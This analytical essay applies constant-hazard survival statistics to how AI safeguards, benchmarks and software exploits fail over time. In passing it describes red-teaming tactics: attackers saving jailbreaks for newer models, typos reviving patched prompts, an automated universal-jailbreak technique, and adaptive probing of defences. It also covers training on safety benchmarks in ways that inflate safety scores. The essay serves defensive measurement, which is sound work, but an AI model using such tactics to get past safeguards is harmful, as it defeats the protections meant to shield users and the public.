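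The estimated effect of age is even more distorted if attackers are waiting for a particular model. An attacker might find a jailbreak for the current model, save it, and use it when a more capable model comes out. If the company retires the old safeguard in the meantime, the record lists it as unbroken, while its replacement fails within days of launch. New safeguards would then seem much riskier than old ones, even if attackers had been equally able to break both.

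## Do benchmark questions wear out at a constant rate?

Benchmark questions probably don't wear out at a constant rate. A benchmark is a set of questions that researchers use to compare AI models, and it stops being useful once the best models answer nearly all of them correctly. On FrontierMath, a well-documented mathematics benchmark, an unsolved problem was two to seven times as likely to be solved in a given month of 2026 as in a month of 2025. Surveys of many benchmarks have mostly counted how many are worn out at each age, and those counts aren't enough to tell whether the risk of wearing out changes with age.

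Benchmark questions, like AI safeguards, work for a while and then fail, and the dates when they fail are better known than the dates of jailbreaks.

### One question and the whole test

Benchmarks fail in several ways. A benchmark is saturated when the top models score so close to the ceiling that it can't distinguish them. It is contaminated when its questions have leaked into a model's training data, so the model may recall an answer instead of working it out. Developers can also tune a model to a test's format and typical content without seeing the answers. The correct answers to factual questions can also change over time, so a model can lose marks for giving the current answer. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines this last problem.

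A test's hazard can rise with age even if each of its questions has a constant hazard. Suppose a test has 100 questions, each with a constant hazard of 0.05 per month, and counts as saturated once models can answer 90 of them. If models solve each question independently of the others, the test has almost no chance of saturating within two years. The chance is about 5% within three years, 70% within four and 99% within five. The test's hazard rises steeply for the same reason that Raup expected genera to have convex curves.

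### What the surveys counted

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) conducted the first large survey, *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*. They gathered results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing, though only about half had results from three or more dates. They sorted 1,079 score histories by shape. The best score grew fairly steadily in 460, levelled off early in 378, and stalled for a long time before jumping in 241.

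A benchmark's scores may level off because they have reached their ceiling, but Ott and colleagues point out that methods may also have stopped improving or researchers may have lost interest. When researchers lose interest, the data are censored, because nobody knows when the abandoned benchmark would have saturated. Declaring every stalled benchmark dead would also have been wrong for many of the 241 whose scores later jumped.

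Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks between 1 and 114 months old. They compared the best score on each, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, and divided the gap by its standard error, SE, which is the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce:

R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the top five models are practically tied. Akhtar and colleagues rated saturation as high when the index was 0.7 or above, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

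That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. To keep very large tests from dominating, they treated a test with n questions as if it had only √n. MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, therefore counts as having about 22. Its top five scores run from 98.2% to 99.2%, and its index is 0.92. With all 500 questions in the formula, the index would be 0.14, which they would call low. When they checked the effect of using the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five, although the ranking of benchmarks changed little.

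### Why old benchmarks are more often saturated

Akhtar and colleagues found that 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, against 54.5% of those more than five years old. The trend wasn't statistically significant, but they describe age as one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation. That doesn't necessarily mean benchmarks wear out faster as they get older.

The conclusion doesn't follow. The share that has failed by a given age is cumulative, so it rises with age under any hazard above zero, just as the share of people who have ever broken a bone rises with age even if bones don't get weaker. With a constant hazard h, the share saturated by age t is 1 − e^(−ht). Here is the result for a hazard of 0.02 per month:

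| Age | Share already saturated | Chance that an unsaturated one saturates in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 21% | 21% |
| 2 years | 38% | 21% |
| 5 years | 70% | 21% |

Only the last column bears on Van Valen's law.

Taken at face value, the survey's figures even suggest that the hazard falls with age. If 42.9% of the benchmarks under two years old have saturated, the hazard in those two years must average at least 0.023 per month. At that rate, at least 75% of the benchmarks over five years old should have saturated, but only 54.5% had. To match that figure, the hazard between ages two and five would have to average 0.006 per month or less.

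That apparent fall is no more trustworthy than the apparent rise. It depends on the assumption that old benchmarks faced the same risk in their first two years as recent ones do, but models now improve much faster. Akhtar and colleagues also mostly kept benchmarks that had up-to-date scores and appeared in at least five developers' reports, so old tests that saturated and fell out of use were less likely to be included. They call for data that follow each benchmark continuously, which would fix both problems.

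A related study avoids some of this by following the same claims over time. Owen Queen and James Zou of Stanford used 20 models to retest 50 widely cited findings about language models, many of them about things the models did badly. Turner (2026) reports in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* that most had disappeared or become much weaker within 15 months of publication. Under a constant hazard, that would mean a half-life of less than 15 months, but this single figure is equally consistent with a hazard that rises or falls over time.

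### FrontierMath

The research organisation Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024. According to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026), the main set has 300 problems that can take expert mathematicians hours or days. Epoch AI keeps all but ten of them private, though OpenAI, which funded the work, has access to some. Digital Applied (2026) reports that every model scored below 2% at launch.

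Forecasts of how long the benchmark would last varied in accuracy. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a median forecast of 40% for the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%. In August 2025, the writer Benjamin Todd predicted 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models reached 94% by September 2026 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The benchmark was nearly used up in 22 months, more than three years earlier than Todd had predicted, though his forecast was more bullish than most.

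Todd attributes part of the error to thinking in percentage points, when a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Odds, the ratio of solved problems to unsolved ones, show this. They rose from about 2:98 at launch to 40:60 at the end of 2025, growing 31% a month, and then grew 42% a month until September. At the earlier pace, the score would still have reached 88% by September.

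If we assume that a problem stays solved once the best model has solved it, we can calculate the problems' hazard from the same scores. The unsolved share fell from 98% to 60% in the first 13 months and from 60% to 6% in the next nine. The average hazard therefore rose almost sevenfold, from 0.04 to 0.26 per month.

Part of the rise may come from mistakes in the problems. Epoch AI released a corrected version in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the original problems, according to Digital Applied, or in a third of them, according to Miller's *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors* (2026). *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, an earlier Epoch AI analysis, gave 10% as a cautious estimate. Scores went up after the correction, and the 94% presumably refers to the new version. If, in the extreme case, no model could have got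 credit for any of the faulty 42%, models would have solved 69% of the sound problems by the end of 2025, and the hazard would still have doubled, from 0.09 to 0.18 per month.

But all the problems in the main set are about the same age, so we can't separate the effect of age from that of the calendar date. Faster progress in AI during 2026 would raise the hazard for new and old problems alike. Epoch AI added 50 problems in mid-2025, but deliberately made them harder, so comparing them with the older problems wouldn't be a fair test of age.

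### A fixed difficulty and a rising ability

There is good reason to expect the hazard to rise with a question's age, because models improve while the question's difficulty stays fixed. An attacker who guesses at random, by contrast, has the same chance of success on every try. In the simplest case, a model solves every question below its level of ability and none above it. A question then has no risk of being solved until models reach its level, and is solved as soon as they do.

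What a whole set of questions looks like depends on how its difficulties are spread. If most are of middling difficulty, with fewer very easy or very hard ones, the share still unsolved at age t follows roughly

S(t) = 1/(1 + e^(g(t − m)))

where m is the month in which models reach the halfway mark and g is the monthly growth rate of the odds. The hazard, again the growth rate of −ln S(t), is

hazard = g × share already solved

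With g at 0.3, close to the FrontierMath figure, the hazard is 0.006 per month when models have solved 2% of the questions, 0.12 at 40% and 0.28 at 94%.

But a set with a different spread can have a constant hazard. Suppose ability starts at zero and rises by an amount v each month, and the share of questions harder than d is e^(−d/β), so that each step up in difficulty leaves proportionally fewer questions. After t months ability has reached vt, and the share still unsolved is

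S(t) = e^(−vt/β)

This is an exponential curve with a constant hazard of v/β. It would be a straight line on Van Valen's plot, even though every question went from completely safe to certain failure on a predictable date. If the set had a longer tail of extremely hard questions, the hazard would fall with age. So a benchmark's survival curve depends as much on the choice of questions as on anything that happens to a question over time.

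A similar dispute has arisen over how long AI agents can work before they fail. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that an agent has a constant hazard of failing for each minute a human would need for the task, which would give it a half-life. Later analyses fitted Weibull shapes of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models, and Ord concluded that the hazard probably declines. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that comparing success across tasks can't distinguish a hazard that changes during a task from hidden differences between tasks.

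### Leaked questions

Contamination should depend on the calendar date. Suppose developers copy the whole web every six months, and authors publish questions at random times. On the day of the copying, every clean question leaks, whatever its age, and none leak on other days. Old and new questions therefore have the same hazard on any given date. But if an analyst combines data from different dates and groups the questions by age, the hazard seems to rise from 0.2 per month at one month old to 1 per month at five months, because every question leaks within six months.

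Researchers usually look for leaks by comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data end. The differences are often modest. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that three models did better on competition problems from before their cutoffs, by 14.4% in the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only a fifth of the problems came from after that model's cutoff, so a harder year of competitions could explain some of the gap. In *InteractBench* (2026), scores on programming problems changed gradually with the year of release, with no sudden drop.

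*Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) showed that the wording of questions strongly affects whether accuracy drops after a model's training cutoff. A language model wrote 1,643 multi-step questions based on mathematics and physics papers from a 26-month period, and eight models answered them. Accuracy was 2.2 percentage points higher on papers from after the cutoff, whereas a leak into the training data should make it lower. When models instead filled in words blanked out of the papers' abstracts, most did worse on the later papers, by up to about five points. Rewriting the problems in LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark known for a clear drop after the cutoff, removed the drop.

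The result resembles what happened with jailbreaks, where a few typos made prompts work again after a new model version had stopped them. A leak seems to spoil a particular wording sooner than it spoils the underlying problem. The result may also mean that rewriting only hides a leak from this kind of test, since a model could still benefit from having read the paper.

Some benchmarks regularly replace their questions to limit the effect of leaks. They have still saturated by Akhtar and colleagues' measure, on which LiveBench scores 0.99 and LiveCodeBench 0.77. However, LiveBench's top models were tied at only about 79%, so progress may have stalled before they mastered the test. Keeping questions secret also made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a benefit. Neither replacing questions nor keeping them secret stops models from getting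 better at the kind of question the test contains.

### Tests of refusal and of dangerous skills

Safety benchmarks lose their usefulness too. OpenAI first supplemented its standard set of prohibited requests with a harder "challenge" set because recent models did very well on the standard one. In August 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card described the standard set as "relatively saturated". OpenAI planned to replace it with a harder set that resembles real conversations, which it had already introduced with ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update* still used the replacement a year later, so the replacement's lifetime is censored at about a year.

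When scores are close to 100%, small differences matter more for safety than for most other skills. Suppose one model gives a harmful answer to four of 400 prompts and another to two, so that they score 99.0% and 99.5%. Chance could easily account for the gap, but if the rates are real, the first model gives harmful answers twice as often. A gap of that size would reach the usual threshold of statistical significance only with about 2,300 prompts per model.

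Collections of jailbreak prompts have an additional weakness, because companies patch the prompts that circulate. A benchmark built from the prompts that Shen and colleagues tested would have shown a very large gain in safety after a single update to GPT-3.5, though much of that gain seems to have come from the model recognising the prompts' wording. The experiment measured how often prompts worked, but not how well they separated one model from another. How long jailbreak benchmarks can keep separating models is still largely unmeasured.

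Developers can speed up the decline by training on the test material. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes building 830 to 1,330 training examples from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests for testing safeguards. The researchers rightly measured the results on other benchmarks, but a later HarmBench score for a model trained this way would overstate its safety. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* warns of a cruder version, in which a system can score better under attack than without one because its developer trained it to recognise the style of a jailbreak and refuse whatever comes with it, even a harmless request.

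Tests of dangerous skills are also wearing out. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that models are improving faster than the benchmarks that measure their hacking ability. Epoch AI found that forecasters underestimated 2025 progress on one of these benchmarks, Cybench, by 20 percentage points. A worn-out refusal test can make a model look safer than it is. With a worn-out hacking test, the developer knows that the model is capable but can't tell whether its successor is slightly better or ten times better, and so can't judge how strong its safeguards need to be.

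## What do longer records from software security show?

Software security has decades of records showing when failures happened, but they don't follow a single pattern. A secret software flaw is most likely to become known in its first year, and after that the risk stays roughly constant. People tend to find few flaws in a new release of a program at first, then find them faster. New tools for finding flaws raise the risk for old and new code at the same time. Of these, a release is the closest counterpart to an AI safeguard, because the first flaw found in it ends its clean record.

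### Secret exploits

A zero-day vulnerability is a software flaw that has no public fix, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, analysed a private group of exploit developers' records of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. They call the group BUSBY. They measured each exploit's lifetime from when the developers found the flaw to when somebody else disclosed it. A secret exploit is therefore comparable to a jailbreak that its finder keeps private, and *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* makes the same comparison.

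Ablon and Bogart estimated lifetimes from 127 of the exploits. The median was 5.07 years. A quarter lasted 1.51 years or less, and another quarter lasted 9.53 years or more. They estimated the average at 6.90 years, with a 95% interval from 5.39 to 8.84.

Some of these figures are less certain than others. About half of the exploits were still secret when the record ended, so the average comes from extending the survival curve, assuming a constant hazard estimated at 0.145 per year. The 9.53-year figure depends on a single exploit, the only one in the sample disclosed after its eighth year.

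Ablon and Bogart judged the hazard fairly constant, but their yearly counts suggest an exception. The hazard in this table is the number of disclosures divided by the total years of observation, assuming that exploits leave the record evenly through each year.

| Year of the exploit's life | Under observation at the start | Disclosed | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127 | 26 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 96 | 10 | 0.11 |
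| 3 | 79 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 62 | 5 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 50 | 6 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 34 | 3 | 0.11 |
| 7 to 11 | 21 | 5 | 0.13 |

The first-year hazard is twice the average for later years. If the hazard were constant, the probability that 26 or more of the 63 disclosures would fall in the first year would be less than 1%. That figure overstates the evidence somewhat, because nobody singled out the first year before seeing the data. Measured in calendar time, the hazard falls after the first year and then shows no visible trend.

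The early fall is most likely due to hidden differences between flaws, since some are much easier to find than others. Ablon and Bogart tested whether the type of flaw, the platform, open or closed source code, or the class of exploit predicted a long or short life. None made a statistically significant difference. Exploits of open-source programs lasted 6.5 years on average, and those of closed-source programs lasted 6.9. Exploits that work remotely lasted 5.1 years, against 7.6 for those that need prior access to the system, but chance could explain even that gap. Ablon and Bogart had 63 disclosures spread over as many as eight kinds of platform, so they could easily have missed real differences.

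The choice of sample probably makes exploits look shorter-lived than they are. Ablon and Bogart left out 21 flaws that disappeared when programmers rewrote the code, and 13 in products whose makers had stopped maintaining them. As far as anyone knew, no outsider had found these flaws. A Kaplan–Meier estimate could have counted them as surviving until the rewrite or the end of maintenance, which would have lowered the estimated hazard. The eight flaws that BUSBY disclosed itself are harder to handle. It disclosed some of them because it thought somebody else was about to find them, so treating all eight as ordinary withdrawals would overstate survival.

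Ablon and Bogart also report that outsiders discover about 5.7% of a stockpile in a year, although a hazard of 0.145 implies 13.5%. The 5.7% figure is a median over one-year periods, and its denominator includes the abandoned and rewritten code. Anyone quoting a yearly failure rate for safeguards would have to say which safeguards are in the denominator.

### How old flaws are when someone fixes them

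A flaw exists before anybody finds it, so its age can also be counted from the day a programmer wrote it. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, estimated this lifetime for 5,436 flaws in 11 open-source projects, including Linux and Firefox. They had records of which change introduced 1,171 of the flaws, and estimated the dates of the rest from the history of the lines that each fix altered. In tests against known dates, the estimates for single flaws were often wrong by two years or more, but the errors mostly cancelled out in the averages.

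The average flaw was 1,501 days old, or 4.1 years, when someone fixed it. An exponential curve fitted the lifetimes well up to about 5,000 days, which covers 98% of the flaws. It predicts a median of 1,041 days, and the actual median was 1,078. The average varied widely between projects, from 758 days in the browser Chromium to 3,169 in Tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic.

This looks like strong support for a constant hazard, but the data include only flaws that somebody found and fixed. A ten-year-old project can't contain a flaw that took 15 years to find. The ages of repaired flaws also depend on how many flaws programmers added in each earlier year. Suppose the number they add grows at a rate g per year, and each flaw has a constant hazard h. Among the flaws that people fix in a given year, the number of age t is then proportional to

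e^(−gt) × e^(−ht) = e^(−(g + h)t)

Older flaws are rarer because programmers added fewer flaws in earlier years and because people have already fixed some of those. The distribution of ages is still exponential, but its rate is g + h instead of h, where g is the growth rate of new flaws and h is the hazard, the rate at which existing flaws are fixed. An average age of 4.1 years implies that g + h is about 0.24 per year. If half of that is growth, the hazard is 0.12 per year and the average flaw lasts about eight years.

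The same problem can make lifetimes seem to change over time. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the average age of repaired flaws rose by about 43 days per year across all projects, and by about 155 days per year for Linux flaws with known dates. But suppose a project adds flaws at a steady rate and each has a hazard of 0.05 per year, so the true average lifetime is 20 years. Flaws fixed in the project's tenth year are 4.6 years old on average, and those fixed in its twentieth year are 8.4 years old. The average rises by about 140 days per year, although the hazard never changes, because an older project can contain older flaws. Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that flaw ages closely track the overall age of a project's code.

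Their results are therefore consistent with a constant hazard over calendar time, but don't establish it. They also found no significant difference in lifetime between types of flaw within Linux, Chromium or Firefox. Lifetimes did differ by type when they pooled all the projects, but only because some types are more common in projects where flaws last longer.

### From one flaw to a whole product

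A flaw can last for years in a product that somebody breaks within weeks. If a product has n flaws, and each has the same constant hazard h and is found independently of the others, then

hazard of the first break = n × h

average time to the first break = 1/(nh)

If each flaw lasts 6.9 years on average, as Ablon and Bogart estimate, a product with 50 flaws would go only 50 days on average before someone found the first. A safeguard corresponds to the whole product rather than to a single flaw, so it would be a serious mistake to forecast its lifetime from the five-year median for exploits.

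Short-lived flaws don't make a product safe either. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues compared the browser Firefox with the operating system OpenBSD. Firefox's flaws didn't last as long on average, but it had almost ten times as many flaws relative to its size.

Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, measured the time to the first break directly by recording when the first exploitable flaws in each of 700 releases of 38 widely used software packages became public. The median wait for the first flaw was 110 days. Under the simple model above, 16 flaws with an average life of 6.9 years would produce almost exactly that wait, but the real number of flaws could be very different because the two studies measure different kinds of discovery.

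Clark and colleagues call the time from a release to the discovery of its first flaw the honeymoon. The honeymoon was longer than the wait between the first and second flaws in 62% of releases, and the median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54. If the hazard were constant, these figures would be about 50% and 1. Fixing the first flaw should, if anything, make the second wait slightly longer, because fewer flaws remain. Differences in quality between products can't explain the result, because each comparison is within a single release. The hazard therefore seems to rise after launch when measured in calendar time.

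They attribute the rise to attackers getting to know the software. About 77% of the first flaws also affected earlier versions, so most of them weren't easy to spot. The honeymoon ratio was almost twice as high when the first flaw was new to the release as when the release had inherited it, which suggests that attackers have a head start on code they have already studied. A new version of an AI classifier that reuses much of the old one might give attackers the same head start.

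The evidence that age itself raises the risk is weaker than the 62% makes it seem. Clark and colleagues point out that the first discovery may speed up the second, because attackers learn where to look, gain a method they can reuse or infer that the product is weak. In that case the hazard jumps after a break, and an unbroken release needn't become riskier as it ages. The 700 releases also aren't independent, because versions inherit flaws and one disclosure can reveal the first known flaw in several of them on the same day.

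The result also depends on whether to count first flaws that were already public when the release came out. These make up about a fifth of first flaws, and including them lowers the median wait from 110 days to 83 and the median ratio from 1.54 to 1.0. A constant hazard would also give a ratio of 1.0, but it wouldn't produce so many failures on the first day. The data fit better with some releases being broken at launch and many of the others having a low risk at first.

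Over several years, discoveries of flaws in old code can become rarer. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) followed OpenBSD through 15 versions and seven and a half years. At the end, 61% of its lines of code dated from before the first version they studied, as did 62% of the flaws reported during the period. They found strong statistical evidence that reports of these older flaws were declining. The newer code made up 39% of the lines and had 38% of the reported flaws, but it had usually been in use for less time, which suggests that it produced more reports per line per year than the old code.

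But reports can decline even if the remaining flaws are no harder to find. Suppose inherited code starts with 100 flaws, each with a constant hazard of 0.2 per year. People find about 18 in the first year and eight in the fifth, because fewer are left. The product's hazard of a new break falls with calendar age, even though each flaw's hazard stays constant. Ozment and Schechter's result is good news for OpenBSD's users under either explanation. It is also compatible with the quiet start that Clark and colleagues found, because discoveries can speed up in the first months and slow down years later.

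Shi and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox. Both programs became more secure over time, although newer code wasn't necessarily safer than older code had been. The programs improved while developers maintained them as a whole, so the records don't show what would happen to a version that nobody repaired. A classifier would improve in the same way only if patches removed weaknesses faster than retraining added new ones.

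### When new tools arrive

A new way of finding flaws can suddenly change the risk. Ablon and Bogart give the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that exploited flaws in how computers handle fonts. After researchers learned this, many people started looking for similar flaws and nearly eliminated the whole class, regardless of their age.

Websites can be modelled in this way too. Liu, Smola and colleagues (2016), in *Attributing Hacks*, estimated the chance that a site gets hacked from traces of the software it runs. In their model, the hazard for a site is the sum of the hazards from its components:

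site's hazard on date t = background hazard on date t + hazards of its components on date t

In the model, each component's hazard can jump when an exploit for it starts to circulate and drop when attackers lose interest. The data included roughly 49,000 sites from two lists of compromised sites and a much larger random sample for comparison. The model predicted hacks in data held back for testing better than a standard model with constant component effects. A version that let hazards rise but never fall fitted slightly less well than the full model.

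These results support a hazard that depends on the date, but they can't test whether it depends on age. The model has no term for a site's age, so two sites with the same software have the same modeled risk on any given day. The model also has a built-in assumption that changes are abrupt, so the jumps in the fitted curves come partly from that assumption and not only from the data.

A closer precedent for AI is the fuzzer, a program that feeds huge numbers of unusual inputs to other software to see what makes it fail. Modern fuzzers came into wide use on open-source projects in about 2016. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected the average age of repaired flaws in Linux to rise as fuzzers uncovered very old ones, then to fall as they caught new ones quickly, but it did neither. Memory errors, which fuzzers are especially good at finding, followed the same trend as other flaws.

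Fuzzing still made a difference. One fuzzer alone led to more than 3,000 fixes in Linux, but most of those bugs never received an entry in the public vulnerability list that the study used. The discoveries were also spread over time. Researchers reported one batch of flaws in Linux's USB code in 2017 and another in 2019, and new methods kept finding flaws in code that people had already tested heavily.

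Average age is also a poor measure of a change like this. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws in old code and 200 in new code, each with a hazard of 0.01 per month. People find about ten old flaws and two new ones in a month. If a new tool raises every hazard to 0.05, they find about 49 old flaws and ten new ones the next month. Discoveries have increased about fivefold, but their average age has hardly changed. The average age would rise at first only if the tool helped more with old flaws than with new ones.

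AI models that find software flaws should have the same kind of effect. A model such as Claude Mythos 5 can examine a 15-year-old driver as readily as code from last week, so its arrival raises the hazard of both at the same time. Among programs launched together, the hazard would appear to rise with age, even though the model's arrival caused the increase.

The increase may differ between old and new code. Old code often looks safer because people have already removed the flaws that older methods can find. If an AI model finds a different kind of flaw, old code could lose much of that advantage.

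Analysts could measure the increase by comparing the share of existing flaws of each age that people find per month before and after the AI tools arrive. A count of flaws that AI has found wouldn't be enough, because it also depends on how many people use the tools and how much code they search. The total number of flaws is unknown, but analysts could estimate the share by planting artificial flaws of known age or comparing what independent teams find.

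Faster discovery would shorten both kinds of lifetime. If AI raised every hazard fivefold, the average secret exploit would last 1.4 years instead of 6.9, which would hurt anyone who stockpiles exploits. The product with 50 flaws would last ten days before its first break instead of 50. Whether its users would be safer depends on who finds the flaws first and how quickly the maker fixes them.

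## Does the comparison survive the fact that defenders revise their systems?

Van Valen's law could still apply to AI safeguards even though engineers improve them on purpose. Natural selection improves species too, and Van Valen proposed the Red Queen hypothesis to explain why their risk of extinction stays the same anyway. The comparison depends on attackers cancelling the gain from each revision. So far they seem to have cancelled part of it. Safeguards have become harder to break where companies invested heavily, but attackers can still break them.

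### A safeguard that keeps up and one that doesn't

A species keeps adapting for as long as it exists, so its closest counterpart is a safeguard that its owner keeps revising. A classifier that nobody updates is more like a species that has stopped evolving while its enemies keep evolving.

Suppose a new classifier has a hazard of 0.05 per month, and better attacks double the hazard of any fixed classifier every six months. One company never updates its classifier. Another revises its classifier every six months, and each revision halves the hazard, so the hazard rises from 0.05 to 0.1 between revisions and returns to 0.05 at each one.

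| Classifier | Lasts the first year | Year-old ones that last another year |
|---|---|---|
| Never revised | 27% | 0.6% |
| Revised every six months | 42% | 42% |

The revised classifier behaves as Van Valen's law predicts from one year to the next, even though its hazard rises between revisions. But this is true only if each revision exactly offsets what attackers gained. If each revision cut the hazard by two-thirds instead of half, the hazard would end up a third lower every six months.

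Nothing obvious forces attackers and defenders into balance. A company might spend more on safeguards after an embarrassing break and less after a quiet year, which would push the hazard back towards some usual level, but that's a guess. It might also keep investing and pull ahead of attackers.

### What companies can do that species can't

Natural selection can't adapt a species to a danger that has never occurred, but a company can prepare for an attack before anyone tries it. Anthropic says that in the month before Fable 5's launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams. But foresight helps only with attacks that somebody has imagined, and the Red Queen argument is about the rest.

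Companies can also learn from failed attacks by keeping records of what their filters blocked. Attackers learn from failures too. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) points out that an attacker who reads each response and revises the next attempt can find where a defence fails. The company's records are also skewed toward attacks it already stops, which are the easiest for it to study.

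Companies should have a big advantage over mammals because they can adopt a rival's filter design, whereas a mammal can't borrow a rival's immune system. Timm and colleagues say that publicly described methods, already in use at other developers, could have prevented the failures they found in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But two large companies hadn't applied these methods well enough to stop the attacks.

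A company can withdraw a product and bring it back, as happened with Fable 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the outcome as a fragile truce between the company and the Trump administration. The product's return matters less for the law than it might seem, because the withdrawn version has a censored lifetime and the returning version counts as a repaired system.

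Revisions have drawbacks that limit how far a company can go. The classifier that Anthropic trained after Amazon's report flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Some revisions, such as the one described in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), are meant to reduce false alarms rather than strengthen a safeguard. Such a revision might leave the classifier as hard to break as before, or make it easier to break, so an analyst can't assume that every update is a repair.

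### Attackers choose their targets

Timm and colleagues warn that if one model refuses to help attackers, they can look for another that will. Predators don't have this advantage, and it makes the effect of a revision harder to measure.

Suppose attackers spend 100 expert hours a month, split equally between two companies, and each safeguard has a hazard of 0.001 per hour of attack. Both then have a hazard of 0.05 per month. If the first company makes its safeguard twice as hard to break, and attackers respond by moving half of the hours they spent there to the second company, the first company's hazard falls to 0.0125 per month. That is a quarter of what it was, although the safeguard is only twice as strong. The second company's hazard rises to 0.075 per month, although its safeguard hasn't changed. A company that knows only its own monthly record would therefore overestimate how much it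 had improved its safeguard. Measuring age in hours of attack would avoid this error. The company can also underestimate the improvement if the better-defended model is more capable and attackers want it more.

Attackers also share tools, so one discovery can break many safeguards. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Simpler methods also transfer between models. Some of the building blocks Timm and colleagues tested raised attackers' success on both Grok and Gemini in every domain, though others helped only for some combinations of model and domain.

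Shared techniques don't contradict Van Valen's law, provided that they hit old and new safeguards equally. They do undermine the usual estimates of a hazard, which assume that safeguards break independently. If each technique breaks m safeguards at once, and the record contains n breaks, the typical error in the estimated hazard, as a fraction of the hazard itself, is about

√(m/n)

With 12 independent breaks, m is 1 and the typical error is 29%. If the same 12 breaks came from three techniques that each broke four safeguards, the error would be 58%, because three techniques provide only three separate pieces of evidence about how often new techniques appear, however many safeguards each one breaks.

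The chance of several safeguards failing together also increases. If two safeguards each have a hazard of 0.05 per month and break independently, the chance that both break in a given month is 0.24%. If 0.02 of each hazard comes from techniques that break both, the chance is 2.1%, nearly nine times as high. The second figure matters to anyone who relies on two companies' filters as backups for each other.

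### What a repair does to a safeguard's age

Reliability engineers have long dealt with machines that fail, get repaired and fail again. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (Lindqvist, 2006) reviews their models, which differ mainly in how a repair affects the machine's age.

A perfect repair, like a full replacement, returns a machine's hazard to that of a new one. A minimal repair gets the machine working again but leaves its hazard where it was just before the failure. Engineers call these outcomes "as good as new" and "as bad as old" (*Objective Bayesian Inference for Repairable System Subject to Competing Risks*, 2018). The standard example of a minimal repair is fitting a new water pump to an old car (*Multiple repairable systems under dependent competing risks with nonparametric Frailty*, 2020). The car runs again, but everything else in it is as worn as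 before.

Most real repairs are imperfect and lie somewhere between. Engineers describe them with a virtual age, the age of an unrepaired machine in the same condition. If z(t) is the hazard of a new machine that has reached age t without failing, and v is the virtual age right after a repair, then

hazard at time t after the repair = z(v + t)

A perfect repair sets v to zero, and a minimal one leaves v at the machine's age just before the repair. An imperfect repair might halve that age. Another model treats each repair as perfect with some fixed probability and minimal otherwise.

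Suppose a safeguard's hazard rises with age, at 0.02 per month for every month since launch, and it first breaks when it is ten months old. The repair makes a large difference to what happens next:

| Repair | Virtual age afterwards | Hazard right after the repair | Median wait until the next break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | 0 months | 0 per month | 8.3 months |
| Imperfect repair that halves the age | 5 months | 0.1 per month | 4.7 months |
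| Minimal patch | 10 months | 0.2 per month | 3.0 months |

If the hazard is constant at 0.1 per month instead, the median wait is 6.9 months in all three cases. Lindqvist points out that reducing a machine's virtual age doesn't affect its failure rate when the hazard is constant. So if safeguards have a constant hazard, replacing one with a fresh copy of equal strength doesn't change its risk of being broken. A revision lowers that risk only if it makes the safeguard stronger than it was at launch.

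If a new version of a safeguard reuses much of the old one, attackers may have a head start, as Clark and colleagues' software records suggest. In that case, the new version has a virtual age above zero on its first day.

### When the gaps between breaks get longer

Virtual age can describe repairs that undo wear, but not steady improvement beyond the original design. For that, engineers often use a power law. NIST's *NHPP power law*, a page from the handbook of the US standards institute, gives the expected number of failures by time t as

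M(t) = at^b

and the failure rate at time t as the slope of that curve:

m(t) = abt^(b−1)

The number a sets how frequent failures are overall. If b is below 1, failures become rarer as the developer fixes problems. If b equals 1, their rate stays constant, and if b is above 1, they become more frequent. For a company's whole series of safeguards, b would measure how well defenders are keeping up with attackers. In a Red Queen race where attackers cancel out the benefit of every revision, b would be 1.

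The gaps between breaks can get longer even though each version obeys Van Valen's law. Suppose a company releases a new version of its safeguard after every break. Each version has a constant hazard, lower than the one before:

| Version | Hazard per week | Average life | Average date of its break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 week | Week 1 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 3 weeks | Week 4 |
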